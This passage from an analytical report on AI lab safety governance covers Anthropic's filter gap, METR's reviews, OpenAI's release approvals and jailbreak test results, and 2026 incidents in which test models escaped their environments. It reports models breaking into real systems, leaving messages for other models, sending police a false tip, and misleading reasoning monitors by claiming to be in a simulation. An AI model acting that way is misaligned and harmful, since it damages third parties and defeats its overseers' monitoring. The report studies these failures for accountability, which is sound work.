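The most serious disclosure in the August report was a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are AI filters that block a model from helping someone make such a weapon, and first released models with them in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers.

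The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside suppliers vetted the contractors, and many of those suppliers could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic says such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for instance as a red-teamer, who is paid to try to make the models misbehave.

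The cause was a setting intended for internal use that switched off both blocking and logging, so none of this traffic reached the people who review suspicious conversations. Observers in the Copenhagen operating theatre could compare a false record with a video, but here the monitoring system had no record of the traffic, and a reviewer who sampled its logs would have seen nothing wrong.

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic discovered the problem, so it is unclear whether one of the company's own checks caught it. The Next Web does describe another failure on the same platforms, which an outside tip revealed in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get direct access to Anthropic's models and used them for other purposes. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among the most capable and was exposed for about two weeks without biological filters. Anthropic contained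 the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The tip came in the same month that the filter gap closed, which may be a coincidence.

Anthropic approved and published its February report while the filters were still off. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as "very low". It had not considered the feedback platforms as a place where the risk could arise. In August it changed the February rating to "low".

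An auditor checking the procedure behind the February report could have found the drafting, criticism and signatures all in order. The mistake came earlier, when Anthropic listed the places to look and left out platforms that 50,000 people were using. More signatures would not have helped unless a signatory had known about those platforms and thought to ask about them.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to examine everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations about subjects with both harmless and harmful uses.

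This is fairly reassuring, but an attacker could have hidden most easily among the red-teaming transcripts, and staff read only 30 of about 378 of those. If 34 of the 378 had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. Reading the rest would have taken a few people perhaps a week. The search also depended on Claude Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous requests, and planting known examples would be a good way to measure how many it misses.

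Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely to exist.

The reporting routine deserves some credit for the disclosure, whatever led to the discovery. Under the policy, each report must describe noteworthy cases in which safeguards differed from the previous report's description. Without that rule, Anthropic could have corrected the setting and told nobody. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely and often criticises them, had doubted that periodic risk reports would be worthwhile. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits having been wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Mowshowitz qualifies this favourable view with "if we presume they are not silently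 omitting the worst of it". Outside reviewers with enough access could test that presumption.

### METR's reviews

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR published the review in May in two versions, an original and an update reflecting changes Anthropic was planning, and expected the company to revise its public report accordingly. The review therefore seems to have produced a correction, though more than two months after the report came out.

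The terms of METR's work then changed quickly. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final wording. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report under quite different terms.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the text |
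|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section (October) | Only the internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Automated research section (November) | The private report, extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

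Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They changed some wording and improved part of their method after hearing from Anthropic, but did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as doubts about Anthropic's methods but agreement that the risk was low. A reviewer who sees only the report can find faults in its reasoning but will miss any filter gap that its writers don't know about.

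For the November review, METR's staff worked much more like embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its data and employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They took no payment, which avoids the most obvious problem with the auditors in Gujarat, but they accepted free use of Anthropic's models and still needed the company's permission to be there.

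By then Anthropic had announced wider access for independent evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do their review before this announcement and expected different terms in future.

The extra access led to a disagreement about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

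In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

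The public wording may have been accurate, but readers could not know how close to the line Anthropic thought it was. METR could tell them only because it had seen both versions.

METR also made its own estimate for October 2026, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many tests, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

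The range is so wide that nobody can say confidently whether the true figure is above or below two, so whoever makes the judgement has a lot of freedom. Anthropic currently makes it, even though the result can determine whether the company faces outside scrutiny. If Anthropic had concluded in August that its models crossed the threshold, and the public report had also been heavily redacted, a full external review would have become compulsory.

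The estimate also matters for the reporting schedule. If progress is now twice as fast, six months bring roughly as much change as a year did before, and a report becomes outdated in half the time. The separate analyses of new models partly make up for this.

Embedding evaluators leaves everyone else relying on conclusions drawn from evidence they cannot see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is respectable, since faster progress is one of the dangers under review, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what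 is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR itself found that much of it could support more than one conclusion.

### Who should judge the argument

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its competitors don't.

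Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that stops while others continue may leave the world less safe. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promises to delay if it clearly leads the field and cannot show that the risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. But it expects to often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

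In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of criticisms of Anthropic that included the rewrite, which he said abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied at length and, according to Mowshowitz, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as strict biological filters and the delayed release of a powerful model.

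Anthropic's argument about competition is a serious reason not to promise to stop alone, but a much weaker reason for letting the company's executives decide whether their own risk assessment is good enough. Anthropic could let somebody else rate the risk and remain free to continue, so that the public would at least know when it was going ahead against outside advice. In its own policy, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

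This is more pressing because Anthropic controls the thresholds. Until May 2026, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new definition. The new wording may well describe the danger better, as Anthropic says, but the company raised the threshold just as its models were reaching the old one. The board must approve such changes after consulting the trust, but no outside reviewer has to agree.

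The trust is best placed to bring in outside reviewers, whether or not the executives want them. When the August report came out, The Next Web noted that the trust had not yet used its power to request an external review.

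## Release approvals and safety committees at OpenAI

OpenAI bases its main safety routine on individual releases, whereas Anthropic reports on its risks every few months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI has had some form of release approval since 2021, which is long enough to observe how it handles approvals that are inconvenient.

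### From test results to a decision

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with thresholds set in advance and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

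When a model has crossed a capability threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or recommend strengthening them.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members to one-year terms and also appoint its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The leaders can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

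The board's Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, sits above them and can review decisions and demand reports. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

| Who | Power over a release |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Can advise against it or ask for more tests, but cannot block it |
| Chief executive or delegate | Can approve or stop it, whatever the group advises |
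| Safety and Security Committee | Can delay it |
| Full board | Can reverse the chief executive's decision |

OpenAI promises to keep a record of the reports and of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead. For models above the High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. OpenAI may redact any of this and does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might never find out if Altman overruled the group.

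Directors may not find out automatically either. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the group's reports went to OpenAI's leaders and the board at the same time, according to a company announcement quoted by ETV Bharat. The 2025 version drops that promise and gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports. This routine is weaker because directors have to suspect a problem before they know which report to request. At Blue Bell, no rule required managers to send directors bad test results, and the directors didn't hear about the listeria.

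### The joint board and the test in India

OpenAI's oldest approval routine involved Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft describes a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021, that reviewed powerful models before their first release or their use in another product. The two companies agreed in advance which capabilities would trigger a review, and used the process for GPT-4 and other models.

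But in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. When a former OpenAI employee made the same allegation in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then told The New York Times that some had used an early version and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

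Microsoft could launch without the joint board's approval because it already had the model and owned the search engine. A hospital can likewise start an operation without a checklist. A company can make an approval harder to skip by giving the approver control of something the launch requires, such as the credentials for putting a model into a product.

OpenAI's board apparently learned of the test by accident. Windows Central reports that Altman attended a board meeting without mentioning the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. According to The New Yorker, an employee took a director aside and asked whether she knew about the breach.

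### What directors learned before November 2023

The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

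According to press accounts, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved several new features of GPT-4. Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved all of them. This supports keeping records of approvals, since without them she would have had only Altman's word. It also shows that such records are of little use to a board unless someone asks to see them.

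Former director Helen Toner complained that OpenAI's board lacked the information to judge safety. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Sam Altman's dismissal, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and concluded that the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding doesn't fully answer Toner's complaint. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot see how the firm assessed the briefings the board received.

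Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In October 2025, questioned under oath for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, Sutskever acknowledged that much of the memo relied on what Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told him, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The directors had stopped trusting Altman's briefings, but they had no independent source of information and ended up relying on another executive.

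### The safety committee after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the change, agreed not to in return for commitments on safety.

The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the foundation's board. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can still observe the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.

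On paper this is much stronger than the Preparedness Framework, because the committee no longer has to show that OpenAI broke its own rules and the chair does not have to rely entirely on what managers choose to send him. But the committee still needs a reason to intervene, and it gets most of its information from the company.

There is little public evidence that the committee has used these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of an incident in which two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A month later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training but did not mention the committee. The committee's members may have been closely involved in that decision, or they may have learned of it after executives had made it. An annual public count of the releases the committee had reviewed, delayed or changed would help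 show how involved it is, without revealing anything about the models.

Some critics doubt that the new structure is enough. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, has written to California's attorney general about evidence from Musk's lawsuit. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition argues that OpenAI's leaders weighed its governance structure in terms of their personal gain.

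### The approval of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, so it needed safeguards against its use in serious attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes in unusual detail what the Safety Advisory Group approved.

Hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the filter meant to block dangerous requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that got past the filter on all six test prompts. Other testers found 132 harmful exchanges that the filter failed to block. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when it had up to 200 attempts at each.

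The group still concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI argued that jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find, that it also monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour, and that it would fix the gaps. That may well be right, since the filter is only one of several protections. The tests had a high finding rate, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. It did not publish how bad the results would need to be for the group to advise against release, which makes the group's judgement very hard to dispute.

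The public argument was about a different safeguard, protections against misalignment. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the protections its framework required. A recent California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group was also alleging that OpenAI broke the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

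The framework requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of any model with High cyber capability. But the neighbouring description of the danger mentions models that could escape OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI says it meant to require the protections only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

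The framework's wording was probably ambiguous. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent analysis from April 2025, had already called the document "underspecified" and judged only that High cyber capability would probably trigger the protections. Nathan Calvin disagreed, saying that the text was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it. In either case, OpenAI didn't explain what it had meant until it released a model for which the difference mattered.

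Even on OpenAI's reading, the release depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The company admitted it had no robust test for such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

The evidence in OpenAI's safety report is mixed. American government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI described signs of better "long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks, and it failed the hardest of OpenAI's own exercises in evading defences. The model may well have fallen short of the framework's demanding definition.

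OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had High cyber capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It had no definitive proof about autonomy either, but in that case it treated the model as lacking the ability. The cautious assumption about cyber capability triggered safeguards OpenAI had already built, while the same assumption about autonomy would have required safeguards it did not have. When the model was used internally, OpenAI reviewed its actions only afterwards, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

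Vague wording makes a sign-off like this one hard to challenge because the company that signs also interprets the rule. To prove the Midas Project's case, someone would have to establish what the framework required and then show that the model had long-range autonomy, for which there is no agreed test. OpenAI also decides which models the framework covers. After security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1 in 2025, the company pointed to language limiting the framework to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, according to CyberScoop. One remedy would be to apply the stricter reading of any unclear rule until the company publicly amends it.

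California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the dispute was still unresolved in July. By then OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, which is now its official framework under the California law. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to guide its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A future breach of the Preparedness Framework alone would therefore probably be harder to pursue under that law.

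### Reaching the Critical threshold

The Hugging Face incident weakened OpenAI's February defence, since the models involved reportedly operated by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. In a July article by Nolan (2026), Johnston and other critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The incident does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

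Johnston acknowledged that the Critical threshold was vague too. A model can reach it by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether its models had reached the threshold.

It soon had to decide about another model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so.

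Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause. For two weeks, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra projects stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, but some training and testing that already met the new standard continued.

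Whether this was a halt again depends on the wording. Read literally, the rule lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and by mid-August it had specified at least some. Elsewhere, the framework also requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and whether they do is a matter of judgement.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and it reports significant delays to research. The added cost and delays are the best evidence that the thresholds affect what the company does, although public embarrassment over the Hugging Face incident might have produced much the same response without the thresholds.

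In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but sixteen months later it was only starting the rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major frontier training run. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice. The requirement would fill a gap, because release approvals come too late for a model that can do damage during testing.

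It is also unclear who will do the work, which matters because the Safety Advisory Group depends on the people who write its reports for its information. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Scoring frameworks on paper

Outsiders who cannot watch these decisions can compare what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it records a score, the relevant quotations and the reasons for the score.

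Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving new scientific problems. This is especially true of governance, which includes decision-making, audits and board oversight. The median governance score was 20%, but the best existing practices together would earn 75%.

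Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% each for mentioning a similar role. OpenAI was among the eight companies that described no such role. Its Safety Advisory Group does some of the same work, but a rotating panel is harder to hold responsible than a named officer. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often leave it unclear who makes the final decision, but OpenAI's framework clearly assigns it to the chief executive.

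These scores measure written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match what a company does. A developer would keep its points if it appointed a risk officer and ignored the officer's advice, and it would get none for an excellent practice that it never published. If a scored framework had included the Deployment Safety Board, the test in India would not have lowered the score.

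More narrowly, the scores can help a regulator who wants to hold companies to their frameworks identify which promises are specific enough to break, since vague ones are easy to keep. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps like pausing development, and that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

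Checking conduct requires people inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outsiders from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work within it to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They could compare a Safeguards Report with the safeguards themselves. If OpenAI also showed them the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and Altman's decisions, they could report how often the group advised against a release and what happened next.

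## Incident reviews at AI labs after July 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to search their own records, mostly transcripts of what a model wrote and did during a test, to find out whether anything had gone wrong. A hospital, by contrast, usually knows that a patient has been harmed before it begins an incident review.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own transcripts and found that its models had entered real systems too. Both companies had been measuring how well their models could attack computers, and had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

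### From OpenAI's disclosure to Anthropic's searches

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. OpenAI investigated after a security alert on 19 July and connected its models to the intrusion the next day. Its first account was short, and within three days *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller one.

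OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The security firm CrowdStrike had helped check what happened. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated why the models behaved as they did and published their own report the same day. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

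Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three, which it described a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models got into the systems of three organisations, and in the most serious case reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

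The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar problem on 4 August. It had deliberately allowed internet access while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute accepted that its test design was partly to blame, The Record reports. It also searched its older transcripts.

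| Review | Trigger | What the reviewers searched | Incidents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Security alert | Records of training and tests, with no total in the summary | The Hugging Face break-in, plus a few accounts on other services | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, July | OpenAI's disclosure | 141,006 test runs | Three | METR, under a later agreement |
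| UK institute, August | Its own test results | About 40,000 older transcripts | The nine runs it had already found | Separate analysis by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, August–September | A batch missing from the July search | About 481 million transcripts | The same three and one more | METR |

The 40,000 figure comes from iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, which describes that search as still under way. Anthropic's agreement with METR gave METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and interviews with employees, who could share confidential information.

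On 9 October Anthropic described a group of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that one model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder, and others filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the US government's new Super Intelligence Task Force then told AI companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour by their models.

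### Why nobody stopped the models at the time

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw a model leaving messages where other models could read them, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy activity by the models knocked out an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response either did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. The models were online again by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

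OpenAI also had AI monitors that could have caught them. The monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and they covered many of OpenAI's largest training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the system it had in August, when it already knew what to look for, so the July version might have done worse.

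Anthropic's failure was simpler, because it did little to monitor its evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally made automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find incidents as rare as the three in the July report, which took place in six of the 141,006 runs. If Anthropic had checked a random 10% of the runs, it would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and the automated check would still have had to detect the problem.

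Both companies believed the test environments were sealed, so they saw little reason to watch for models getting out. Monitoring was therefore weakest where the models had the fewest restrictions. Anthropic had overlooked its contractor platforms in much the same way. It also could not rely on the victims to complain.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic's second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first, in July, but that ratio makes the July search look worse than it was. In July the company searched only cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The second search included training, many other kinds of test and the logs of subsidiary AI agents, most of which had no obvious connection with the incidents.

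The damaging error was a much smaller one in the search for relevant transcripts. Anthropic had used AI agents for this search so that it could publish quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July Anthropic had described the 141,006 runs as those "where Claude could have obtained internet access", but in September it described them as those where it had "believed" this was possible.

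Anthropic discovered the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Preparing for an outside review thus uncovered an incident that the company's own review had missed. An outsider given only the original 141,006 runs could have checked every one without finding the incident.

For the larger search, Anthropic first scanned all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is good evidence that it could detect cases like those four, but its designers already knew about them, so planting unfamiliar examples would have been a harder test.

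That test would be particularly useful because a model's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation as true. The September search did find that incident, but a reviewer that can be misled in this way might overlook a less blatant one.

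Anthropic revised its explanation as well as its count. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that the systems they were attacking were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself on realising that its target was real. In September Anthropic reported that when it reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Mythos 5, for its part, had seen considerable evidence that it was on the real internet and had explained it away. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they wrote.

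Both July mistakes made the models look better than they were. The quick report was still defensible, because it let the affected organisations start repairing their systems weeks earlier. Anthropic had labelled the report as its current understanding and later corrected it.

### Weak and strong corrective actions

Hospital reviews mostly end in weak actions such as reminders, but the AI companies announced several strong ones.

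| Strength | Change | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Turn off live internet access in internal tests | Anthropic |
| Strong | Block an attempt to leave the test environment before it takes effect, and end the test | Anthropic |
| Strong | Separate risky work so that one breach does not open the internet or other internal networks | OpenAI |
| Medium | Monitor all training and tests in which the most capable models use tools | OpenAI |
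| Medium | Train models to stop when a task is broken or impossible | OpenAI |
| Weak | Ask outside testers to commit to a list of good practices | Anthropic |
| Weak | Write clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern | OpenAI |

Software companies can make strong changes more easily than hospitals, which may have to persuade hundreds of nurses to work differently. For example, an engineer can cut off a test environment from the internet. That is probably the most effective change on the list, because Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

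OpenAI's new monitoring still depends on people to respond to its alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it makes staff pause the activity when they are unsure. In early July, OpenAI let the tests resume although nobody understood what the models were doing.

Training a model is more dependable than training staff in one respect, because every copy of the model gets the result and it isn't lost through turnover. But it doesn't make the model reliable. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Anthropic models still did so about 30% of the time.

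A strong action can also address the wrong cause. OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service in July, but the models got around this technical repair almost at once. The later review covered why they had kept trying. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages. Removing impossible tasks would be a stronger fix than teaching models to give up on them, but impossible tasks are hard to tell from very difficult ones. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved.

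Outsiders know more about what went wrong than about whether the fixes work. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI establish what happened, and METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour. OpenAI did not present either piece of work as a check that it had made the changes it promised. The evaluators it admitted in November are better placed to check this.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its July report, Anthropic encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any. They may have searched for incidents and found none, found some and told only the owners of the affected systems, or never searched.

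In June 2026 Anthropic had reported none of these incidents. The one in January and at least one in April had already happened, but the company didn't know about them. Its silence was therefore not a sign of safety, and silence from its competitors doesn't show whether they have had incidents of their own.

Developers that search their records take a risk that those that search less avoid, much like the companies that reported weak financial controls and then faced more lawsuits. Neither the task force's instruction to report rogue behaviour nor legal deadlines for incident reports remove this problem, because a company can report only what it has found. It would be better to ask each developer to publish how many transcripts it had searched, what kinds of work they came from, and what it had looked for, even if it found nothing.

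### Reviews prompted by publicity

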